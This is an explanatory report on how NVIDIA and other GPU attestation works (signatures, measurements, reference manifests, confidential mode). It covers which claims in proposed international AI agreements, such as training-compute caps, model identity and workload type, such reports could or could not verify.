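# GPU attestation and the claims an AI treaty would need to verify

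## What attestation is and how it works

In remote attestation, one computer sends another signed evidence about its own hardware and software, so that the second computer's operator can decide how far to trust the first. Recent AI data center graphics processors (GPUs) from the American chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD sign reports about their own identity, firmware and configuration. Cloud customers can check these reports before putting private data on a rented machine. The reports also interest people who work on international AI agreements, because rival states would need a way to check what happens inside each other's data centers.

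Most of what the states would want to check concerns AI models. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what output it produces for a given input. Training is the computation that sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using data. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to answer a request. An agreement might cap the computation used for training, allow only certain models to run, or reserve some chips for inference.

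### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, the function NVIDIA uses, produces 48 bytes whether the input is a page of text or a whole operating system. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the two properties that matter: nobody can feasibly construct an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or find two different inputs with the same hash. So if a file on a distant machine has the same hash as a file on the verifier's disk, the verifier can treat the two files as identical. The verifier can't tell what an unfamiliar file contains from its hash, so the hash is useful only to somebody who already has the file or who trusts a list of hashes made by somebody who does.

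A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance of who signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who made it, which probably matters more between states than between a company and its cloud provider. A valid signature does not show that the message is true. If faulty firmware computed a wrong value and the chip signed it, the signature would still verify.

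A public key is only a number, so the verifier also needs evidence that it belongs to a real GPU and not to a program imitating one. The manufacturer provides this evidence in a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. Usually several certificates form a chain, in which the manufacturer's top-level key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs the next certificate, and so on down to the key inside the device. A verifier who has the top-level public key can check the whole chain.

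All of this assumes that signatures are hard to forge, an assumption that has needed a caveat since December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that the US National Security Agency did not specify the affected systems either. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, advising readers to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic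 curves, the two most common families of public-key cryptography.

GPU attestation uses elliptic curves. NVIDIA signs its lists of expected values with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, an industry format for evidence from data-center devices, requires ECDSA on the P-384 curve and leaves a post-quantum version for later. It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses extend to P-384. If they do, someone who knew how to exploit them might be able to forge a report from a GPU that does not exist. Replacing the keys in chips already in use would probably take longer than updating a web server.

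### Measurements, roots of trust and manifests

In attestation, a measurement is a record of one piece of a device's state, usually the hash of some firmware or software but sometimes a raw value such as a hardware setting. A program cannot usefully measure itself, because a corrupted version could return the hash of the clean one, so something else has to measure it first.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of attestation, illustrates the usual solution with a device that starts up in layers. Code in read-only memory runs first. It measures the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system) by hashing it, stores the hash where the bootloader cannot change it, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system. That core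 could then measure an application, adding another set of measurements to the evidence. The designers of the device and its software therefore choose how many layers to measure, and a program above the last measured layer does not appear in the report.

The root of trust is the hardware, keys and first code on which all later checks depend. One of the definitions in NIST's *roots of trust* is a starting point "that is implicitly trusted". Nothing earlier in the chain can measure it, so in practice the verifier accepts it on the manufacturer's word. The verifier has to trust the factory as well as the chip design. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the process for installing signing keys can forge evidence. Where a manufacturer generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, the keys may be protected by a secure enclave within silicon or by a locked building.

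The verifier compares the measurements with a reference manifest, which is the manufacturer's signed list of expected measurements for a given version of firmware or driver. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* defines the general structure for the industry, and NVIDIA also calls its own manifests RIMs. NVIDIA produces them when it builds each GPU driver and each VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware), signs them, and hosts them on a server that verifiers can query. They cover the GPU's hardware configuration, its firmware, parts of its state at start-up and during operation, and the low-level code that the driver loads onto the GPU.

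NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives an example RIM for driver version 590.16 on the GB100, a Blackwell-generation chip. The example lists numbered measurements, each with an expected SHA-384 hash, followed by NVIDIA's signature. If a device's measurements match these hashes, the measured parts of the device are as NVIDIA expected when it released that version. A match does not show what the code does, so the verifier must either rely on NVIDIA's account or study the code.

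### One exchange, step by step

An exchange between a verifier and an NVIDIA GPU runs roughly as follows.

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it to the machine that holds the GPU.
2. The GPU's driver, which runs on that machine, passes the nonce to the GPU. Firmware on the GPU gathers the measurements, attaches the nonce and signs the whole with the device's private key. The product is the attestation report. The messages follow SPDM, the industry protocol by which a device proves its identity and returns signed measurements.
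3. Software on the machine sends the verifier the report and the device's certificate chain.
4. The verifier checks the chain up to the manufacturer's top-level key, and asks a server whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in it.
5. The verifier checks the signature on the report with the device's public key.
6. The verifier checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
7. The verifier fetches the manifests for the reported driver and firmware versions, checks the signatures on them, and compares the expected values with the measurements.

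*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes much the same sequence in NVIDIA's software. Intel's Trust Authority service handles GPU reports for customers, and its published sample result contains a separate entry for each check and one overall value of true or false (Intel, 2026).

The request and the reply pass through software controlled by the operator, the party that runs the chips. But the operator cannot alter a report without breaking its signature, and the verifier will notice if the operator withholds one.

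The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, a matching nonce establishes that the device signed after the verifier generated the number. The measurements themselves may be much older, since a device can take them at start-up and store them until a request arrives. The device's state can also change immediately after it signs. A single report is therefore a snapshot, with no history of what the machine did earlier. The Open Compute Project's format has optional fields for the time since start-up and the number of start-ups, which might help a verifier connect one snapshot to the next, but the specification describes its optional fields as typically non-verifiable and informational.

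The manufacturer is involved in almost every step. For its networking products, NVIDIA vouches for the devices and supplies the expected values, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. For GPUs, it also runs a remote service that performs the checks. Intel's Trust Authority can check GPU reports with a locally deployed verifier instead, but that verifier still gets its manifests and revocation data from NVIDIA. A state could write its own verifying software but would still depend on NVIDIA for the top-level key and the list of good values.

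### Confidential computing and the cloud customer

NVIDIA presents attestation as a check to pass before using confidential computing, a set of hardware protections for data and code while a machine is working on them. It did not build either for arms control. Encryption has long protected data in storage and on the network, but it left a gap while the data was in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this gap for a company that runs a language model on someone else's servers. During inference, the users' prompts, the model's answers and its weights all sit unencrypted in the host's memory. The host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers) and anyone with physical access can read them.

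On the processor side, the remedy is a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer that a customer rents inside a physical one, and the host can inspect it. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the memory with keys the host never has, detects tampering, and signs a measurement (a hash) of the software loaded at launch. The customer built or chose that software, so they know what the hash should be. Intel's version of this technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

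The GPU has a matching setting, confidential mode, in which the host machine cannot read or alter the data and code on the GPU. According to Intel, a GPU in this mode is still not a complete protected environment, because it relies on the confidential virtual machine to establish trust in it and to manage the data going in and out. The GPU starts in confidential mode and exchanges keys with the virtual machine, after which only encrypted data crosses the link between them. When several GPUs work together, the traffic between them is also encrypted. Software in the virtual machine obtains the GPU's attestation report and compares it with the manufacturer's values. A remote customer can request the processor's and the GPU's evidence together, and Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request. If the evidence passes these checks, the customer releases the private data or the key that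 decrypts the model. The Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud describes a similar arrangement to its customers, with the same key exchange and comparison against the GPU vendor's values.

Confidential mode slows GPUs fairly little. On a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% for well-configured inference. The loss was about 10 to 13% for training across all eight, because the GPUs then exchange a great deal of encrypted data. They studied speed and assumed that the security guarantee holds. They also observed that NVIDIA's profiling tool is designed to stop tracing the GPU's work in this mode, to prevent leaks. This hides a customer's work from an inspector as well as from the server's host.

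The design suits a customer who knows what will run and wants assurance about the machine it will run on. This customer distrusts the host but is willing to trust the manufacturer. Under an AI agreement, the distrusted party would be the operator, who may well own the machines, write the software and choose the work. The verifier would be another state or an inspectorate that has seen none of this. The operator's physical possession of the machines would also put the verifier at a disadvantage. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone who holds a device can mount a number of attacks on it, which is why an organization may trust the devices on its own premises and distrust those that others own. The remaining question is what a distrustful state can conclude from a report when nobody has attacked anything, the certificates, signature and nonce are all valid, and every measurement matches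 its manifest.

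## The claims an AI agreement would need to check

A state can judge how useful a valid attestation report is only if it knows exactly what it wants to find out. It has no treaty text to start from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the proposals for international agreements as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. But much of what has been proposed comes down to three claims, each precise enough to be true or false.

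1. Training cap: no developer has trained a model with more than L operations.
2. Model identity: the model that answers requests on a given service is the one that evaluators tested.
3. Workload type: a given set of chips did only permitted kinds of work in a given period.

The training cap covers every model, including those that a developer never released. If T(m) is the total number of operations used to train model m, across all chips and dates, the claim is that T(m) ≤ L for every m, where L is the limit. One model over the limit makes the claim false, wherever the developer trained it, so clean records from a hundred data centers do not establish the claim if there is another data center that the records do not cover.

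Model identity is a much narrower claim. It concerns one service and the machines behind it, so it would stay true even if the operator ran ten untested models elsewhere. At any one moment, it means that two sets of weights are the same. An agreement would probably need them to stay the same for months, because an operator could swap the model after the check. A single answer from different weights during that period would make the claim false. The agreement would also have to settle whether a compressed or lightly retrained copy is still the same model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask for the code that runs the model to match, as well as the weights.

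The workload claim applies to every chip on a fixed list at every moment of a fixed period. In an inference-only data center, an hour of training on one listed chip would make the claim false. The claim doesn't cover chips outside the list, even if they are used for training all year. The agreement would need a list of permitted kinds of work and a rule for jobs that mix different kinds, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then trains on them.

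Taken literally, each of the three claims is false if there is even a tiny violation, and few checks are precise enough to detect one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers only large-scale uses, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. It notes that many verification methods rely on sampling and approximation, and may not distinguish a small violation from noise. Missing small violations matters little for a training cap, since L is itself a large number. It matters more for model identity because, as the paper acknowledges, a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

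### Counting training operations

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the chips first compute the model's prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs about

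6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for AI developers, but only for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, counting them all would overstate the total.

The guidelines also allow an estimate based on the hardware, which is the product of the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieved. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's H100 and assumes 50% utilization in its examples. At 50% utilization, 10,000 H100s would need about 84 days to train the model above, and at 30% they would need 140 days. A verifier who knows only the number of chips and the number of days can therefore calculate only an upper limit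 on the total operations.

Both methods require deciding which operations count. The Commission's general rule for the most powerful models is to include all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer starts from existing weights, the operations that produced those weights count. If it generates 100 samples of synthetic data, keeps the best ten for training and does not publish them, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments, publicly accessible synthetic data, and the training of any larger "parent" model whose outputs the developer used to train this one.

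This makes checking the training cap harder than adding up operations. When a chip runs a finished model to produce text, the work counts as inference if a customer reads the text, but as part of a training total if a developer later trains on it privately. The chip performs the same arithmetic in both cases. Even a perfect counter on every chip would show the verifier only how many operations were run, not which model, if any, to assign them to.

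Two further rules matter near the limit. The Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of numerical precision, although an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. It also accepts errors of up to 30% in the developer's estimate. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, and an agreement with a limit of 10^25 would have to specify whether that is a violation.

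### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The European Union's AI Act uses the limit of 10^25 operations. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than that. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows the figure unchanged in the text consolidated in July 2026. Developers may exceed the limit, but they then take on extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a much lower figure, 10^23, helps to identify which models are general-purpose.

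The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

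It is doubtful that 10^25 is still the right threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. Ansari notes that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's own research center, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26.

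The United States also had a compute rule, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above a set size until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari observes that the American and European rules both relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that neither government had set up an independent technical way to check them. A regulator with legal powers over a company may manage without one, but a rival state probably could not.

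Most treaty proposals would go further than the EU and prohibit training above some limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The last column of the table below applies each rule to the example model of 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

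| Rule | Oversight begins at | Prohibition begins at | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 | none | allowed, with extra duties |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | 10^22 | 10^24 | prohibited |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (proposal) | no figure | 10^25 | prohibited |
| Miotti and colleagues (proposal) | 10^25 | 10^27 | allowed with a licence |
| Aguirre (proposal) | 10^25 | 10^27 | allowed with a licence |

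The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues also set a limit of 10^23 on post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after its main run, so their verifier would have to total the two stages separately.

Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also propose limits on processing speed, of 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips running at peak speed. An inspector could check a cluster's maximum speed by counting its chips on a single visit. To check the total number of operations performed, the inspector would need to know what the chips had done since they were installed.

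### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues start from declarations. The operator confidentially declares which large clusters it owns and what it used them for, and the verifier then tests whether the declarations are accurate and complete. They divide the work into four subgoals, adapting a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses:

- 1.A: the declared uses took place as the operator described them.
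- 1.B: those uses comply with the rules.
- 2.A: the declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- 2.B: the operator has no undeclared large clusters that it could use for violations.

If all four hold, every large-scale use complies, because a use is either declared or undeclared, and an undeclared one must run on either a known cluster or a hidden one. An operator that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest subgoal. Strong evidence about declared work is of little use if nobody is looking for hidden chips. An operator could still exceed the overall threshold by combining a modest amount of undeclared work at a known site with a modest amount at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest addressing this with a lower threshold for each subgoal, perhaps half of the overall one.

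The three treaty claims need different parts of this framework.

| Claim | 1.A | 1.B | 2.A | 2.B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | declared runs are accurate | each model's total is at most L | known clusters hide no other run | no hidden clusters |
| Model identity, for one service | declared weights gave the answers | those weights match the evaluated ones | not needed | not needed |
| Workload type, for listed chips | declared jobs are accurate | all the jobs are of permitted kinds | no time left for other large jobs | not needed |

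Model identity needs the least because it is a positive claim about particular machines. A state might want to verify it for reasons other than safety. One of Baker and colleagues' examples is an agreement to share access to a model, where the state receiving answers from a distant data center would want to know that the promised model had produced them. An agreement might instead require that powerful models be evaluated before operators deploy them widely. That rule covers every large deployment, including any the operator has concealed, so it needs all four subgoals.

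Checking the workload claim can also help verify the training cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier first locate the AI chips, then rule out the facilities that could not support a large training run, and then check that the rest are not conducting one. A data center would pass by showing that it has too few unexplained chip-hours to have violated the cap.

The share of chip time the verifier must account for depends on the limit for a single run. At 50% utilization, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the limit is 10^25 operations, they could complete a forbidden run in 23 days, so the verifier would have to account for about 94% of the year's chip time, or more if the operator could spread one run over several sites. If the limit is 10^27, the same chips would need more than six years to exceed it.

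### Two taxonomies from 2026

Two papers from 2026 sort the same needs in other ways. One, by Ansari, classifies 20 hardware-level mechanisms by function (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and rates how close each is to use. Several correspond to the three claims. For the training cap, Ansari lists meters on the chip that count operations, and proofs of training, which are records that let a verifier replay parts of a run. For workload type, Ansari lists software that classifies jobs by signs such as power use and network traffic. Protected environments on the chip could help with model identity, since they might show that a particular evaluation ran and gave a particular result.

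Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters, proofs of training and protected environments all still need research and development. Workload classification is ready to use when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Ansari considers remote attestation a near-term option if governments build on existing commercial products, but thinks it needs research before it could withstand a state that possesses the chips. Ansari gives protected environments a low rating partly because confidential mode does not yet support work across several GPUs. That reason is out of date, since Asad and Grunseid measured the mode's speed on eight GPUs at once. However, a large training run uses thousands, so their measurement only partly answers Ansari's concern.

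Koopmanschap and Barten classify by what the agreement has to achieve. Their principle is that wherever enough computing capacity exists to break the agreement, that capacity must be under control. From this they derive three sub-problems, each with a test of success:

- Preventing escape from control: no monitored facility violates the agreement.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: all new chips above the threshold go to monitored facilities.
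- Detecting hidden capacity: the verifier finds all existing chips above the threshold and brings them under monitoring.

Preventing escape roughly covers subgoals 1.A, 1.B and 2.A in Baker and colleagues. The other two divide subgoal 2.B into new chips and old ones. This distinction is useful because a state could track new chips from the factory but would have to search for those already sold. The training cap needs all three. Model identity for one service and workload type for a list of chips both belong under preventing escape.

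Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitored facilities than Ansari's ratings would suggest, because they would let inspectors have the chips switched off where monitoring leaves doubt. This solves the problem in a sense, since confirming that a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is computing. But it stops permitted work as well as forbidden work. A state that wants to keep serving models to its hospitals and companies would still need a way to establish the workload claim.

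The search for hidden capacity is expected to fail first as the threshold falls. Running at 50% utilization, 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose in 23 days. Exceeding a limit of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 hidden H100s almost eight months, and a site of that size is far harder to conceal.

### When a verified rule misses its aim

States would presumably care about operation counts only as a means of preventing dangerous capabilities. Baker and colleagues warn that a technical rule may not capture this goal, even if the verifier proves beyond doubt that everyone has followed the rule. They do not try to determine which rules would.

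The training cap is the most exposed to this. Ansari lists several ways to gain capability without much training compute. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, typically for less than 1% of the original compute, or let a finished model reason longer before it answers. A developer can also train a smaller model on a large model's outputs (distillation). The Commission's counting rules exclude the large model's training compute from the small one's total. A cap on all models would catch a large model that a party trained in breach of the agreement, but not one trained before the agreement or by a state outside it.

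Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as being in its early stages, so evaluators might test the right model and still miss a dangerous ability. Proof of the model's identity would not reveal that risk. A data center that ran only inference could also spend a year generating training data for a model elsewhere without breaking a rule against training on its own chips.

Where a rule cannot target the harmful activity precisely, Baker and colleagues recommend setting a conservative threshold and reassessing it periodically. They do not expect any fixed cap to work indefinitely, because improvements in chips and algorithms make violations easier every year. They think verification can keep the newest capabilities under observation long enough for states to prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

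## What an NVIDIA GPU report certifies

The three treaty claims concern models and workloads, but an NVIDIA GPU mostly signs a description of its own hardware and firmware. NVIDIA documents the result of attestation in some detail but publishes much less about how the chip produces it. The fullest account of that process comes from outside the company, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers intercepted messages between an H100, a Hopper-generation chip, and its software, and extracted the chip's certificates and reports. Because most of the firmware is closed, they filled the gaps from NVIDIA's patents and talks, and parts of their account are inference.

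### From a fused key to a signed report

The factory burns a secret key into fuses on each chip. This device identity key is unique and permanent, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it.

The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key, which is separate from its device identity key. When the GPU starts up, code in read-only memory loads and authenticates the first piece of replaceable firmware. The GPU then derives the attestation key pair from the fused secret and measurements of the firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The certificate includes an identifier for the firmware, which the verifier compares with the report. A valid signature therefore ties a report to one chip and the early firmware it loaded.

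NVIDIA's descriptions conflict on which of two internal GPU processors handles attestation. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted part of the chip. But the conflict shows how little an outsider can confirm about the design.

The attestation key's certificate is the last in a chain of five. The GPU supplies that certificate and the one for its device identity key. The driver supplies the other three: a provisioner certificate, a model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate. Because an operator could tamper with the driver, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy for the signature and revocation checks.

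Once the certificate chain passes, the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records. Each record contains a code for the measurement format, a size, and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Each SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes, so all 64 total about 3 kilobytes. A separate data block lists the driver and VBIOS versions.

The verifier uses these versions to find the right manifests. Anyone can download the list of available manifests from NVIDIA's public server and then request one by its identifier, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body. For example, NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 identifies the manifest for driver version 535.104.05 on the GH100, the chip inside an H100. The verifier combines the driver and VBIOS manifests into one list of allowed values, and the GPU fails if any record has a value outside the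 list.

### What the fields in the result mean

NVIDIA's software writes its findings as a list of fields defined in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The current version, 3.0, has six fields for the result as a whole and 31 that give more detail.

The verifying software fills in these fields, not the GPU. That software may be NVIDIA's remote service or a program on the machine itself. In the setup that Gu and colleagues describe, it runs inside the confidential virtual machine. This suits a cloud customer, who controls the virtual machine. Under an AI agreement, the operator would control it, so a finished result with every field set to "true" would be weak evidence by itself. A state would want to choose the nonce, collect the raw report and certificates, and run the checks on its own computers.

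The identity fields give the hardware model, a unique identifier for the device and an identifier for the maker of the firmware. Together with a valid certificate chain, they show that a genuine NVIDIA GPU of the stated model signed the report. A state could use them to count distinct chips and recognize the same chip later. None of the 31 fields gives the GPU's location, its owner or how long it has been running.

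Another field confirms that the GPU's architecture is Ampere or Hopper. This description is probably out of date, because NVIDIA's release notes for the 580 driver (2025) specify which version of the verifying software to use with Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

The version fields give the driver and VBIOS versions as text, for instance 550.90.07 and 96.00.9F.00.01. Other fields confirm that the verifier fetched the manifests for those versions. Because the verifier chooses manifests by the versions in the report, an old release with a known flaw will match its own manifest for as long as NVIDIA provides it. A state would need its own rule about which versions to accept.

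The secure-boot field is either true or false. Secure boot lets the GPU run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The debug field shows whether the GPU's debugging facilities, which engineers use to look inside a running chip, are on. NVIDIA does not specify which measurements the verifier uses to fill in either field.

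The most important field shows whether the records match the manifests, with a single "success" or "fail" for the whole comparison. Version 1.0 of the list also had fields for the numbers and values of any records that failed to match, but version 3.0 does not. A state with the raw report could still work them out.

It is uncertain how many of the 64 records affect this outcome. One field confirms that the driver and VBIOS manifests do not both have an "active" measurement at the same position. The word "active" suggests that some positions may be inactive, in which case a GPU could pass regardless of the values it reported there.

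Thirteen of the 31 fields show whether the verifier could fetch and read the manifests, whether NVIDIA's signatures on them are valid, and whether their certificates are still good. Version 2.0 reduced each certificate chain to one true-or-false value. Version 3.0 gives the expiry date, the status and the reason for any revocation. It also shows whether the revocation server's response contains the verifier's nonce, so an operator can't replay an old "good" response after NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

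### The kernel driver and the numbered measurements

The name "driver manifest" is misleading. In 2025 a developer studying Hopper's attestation compiled a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system with full privileges, and attestation still passed. The developer, who reported the result in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, had expected it to fail, assuming that the manifest contained hashes of the driver's own files.

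The reply on NVIDIA's forum explained why. Small processors inside the GPU run firmware from the flash memory that holds the VBIOS and from files that the kernel driver loads onto the GPU. The GPU measures the firmware from both sources, along with its fuses, and signs the measurements. According to the reply, NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". So if a result gives the driver version as 550.90.07, the GPU is running the firmware that comes with that version. The driver itself could be any program that loads this firmware correctly.

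This is a serious gap for a distrustful state because an operator could presumably alter the kernel driver to leak the keys for traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, or to give other software on the machine a false picture of what the GPU was doing, without changing anything the GPU signs. Gu and colleagues found that the driver negotiates the master secret from which the virtual machine and the GPU derive all of those keys. They also modified the driver to record the commands it sent to the GPU, and could decode 1,588 types. To rule out such tampering, a state would have to measure the driver through the processor's attestation.

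A model's weights, its training data and the programs that run on the GPU's computing cores all reach the GPU after start-up, as ordinary encrypted data. The forum reply does not list them among the things the GPU measures, and *GPU Claims* has no field for them.

Even for the parts the GPU does measure, outsiders can't tell which record covers which part. The manifests give the records generic names such as Measurement_1 and Measurement_2, and NVIDIA does not appear to have published a list of what each one covers for any of its GPUs. If record 17 changed between two reports, a state could see the change but couldn't tell whether it came from a firmware update, a different power setting or something more worrying.

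NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* explains all 51 positions in a network card's attestation report, 31 of which are reserved. Position 11, for example, holds a hash of the card's main firmware, and position 12 a hash of its hardware configuration. Position 14 shows whether anyone is using a debug token, a signed permission that unlocks debugging features, and whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. In the manifest, the expected answer to both is "no". The report therefore covers some of the card's history as well as its current state, which a treaty verifier would value.

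No obvious technical obstacle prevents NVIDIA from documenting its GPUs in the same way. Until it does, a state that owns some of the same GPUs could probably identify a few of the records by changing one setting at a time and comparing the reports.

### How confidential mode shows

No version of the claims list has a field for confidential mode, even though NVIDIA built attestation largely to support that mode.

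The host's administrator, not the customer, chooses the mode. *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) describes a tool for this with three settings: on, off and "devtools". The GPU can store the choice in an attached memory chip and apply it at the next reset. The devtools setting keeps the encryption but unlocks the GPU's performance counters, for developers who need to measure how fast their code runs.

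The clearest evidence that a report distinguishes between these settings is NVIDIA's statement in the 2025 release notes that GPUs started in devtools mode "will be clearly identified, and the attestation will fail". NVIDIA did not explain how. Most likely at least one of the 64 records depends on the mode, and the manifests contain only the values for full protection. If so, a verifier can infer from a successful match that devtools mode was off, although it can't tell which record shows this.

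It is less clear what a GPU would return with confidential mode switched off. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, attestation takes place only after the host enables the mode, the GPU resets, and the driver exchanges keys with the GPU's firmware, in that order. A GPU with the mode off presumably produces either no report or one that fails to match. A state that relied on this would want to confirm it with NVIDIA or test it on its own hardware.

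A GPU that is doing work has not necessarily been attested. In full confidential mode, the driver refuses work until a "ready" flag is set, and NVIDIA describes the flag as a record of whether the system has passed attestation. But according to the 2025 release notes, users can set the flag by hand. This is harmless for a cloud customer, who would only be skipping a check meant for their own protection. But an operator under an AI agreement could skip it too, so the verifier needs the attestation report itself.

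An inspector cannot currently get a passing attestation report from a GPU while also using the GPU's own counters to measure what it computes. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode turns these counters off. Devtools mode leaves them on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

A passing report does not guarantee that confidential mode hides everything, because firmware with weaknesses would still match its manifest. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte range of control registers that the host can address on an H100. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do. They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves their headers and queue positions readable. A hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat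 or drop commands by changing those positions. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### From one GPU to a rack

The first releases protected a single H100. Large models need many GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, through chips called NVSwitches. The table shows how far protection has extended since those first releases.

| System | GPUs protected together | Traffic between the GPUs |
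|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, confidential mode | 1 | none |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | not encrypted |
| B200 (Blackwell), confidential mode | up to 8 | encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | inside the protected domain |

In Protected PCIe mode, eight Hopper GPUs and four switches belong to one confidential virtual machine. The driver encrypts data sent between the processor and the GPUs, but data sent between GPUs is unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches in this mode, so the evidence covers their configuration as well as that of the GPUs. NVIDIA's manifest server has separate entries for switch firmware.

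The 2026 literature contains at least one other outdated statement about multi-GPU support besides Ansari's. In a 2026 conference paper, Gu and colleagues tested a single GPU because their machine did not support more, though they discuss Protected PCIe in an appendix.

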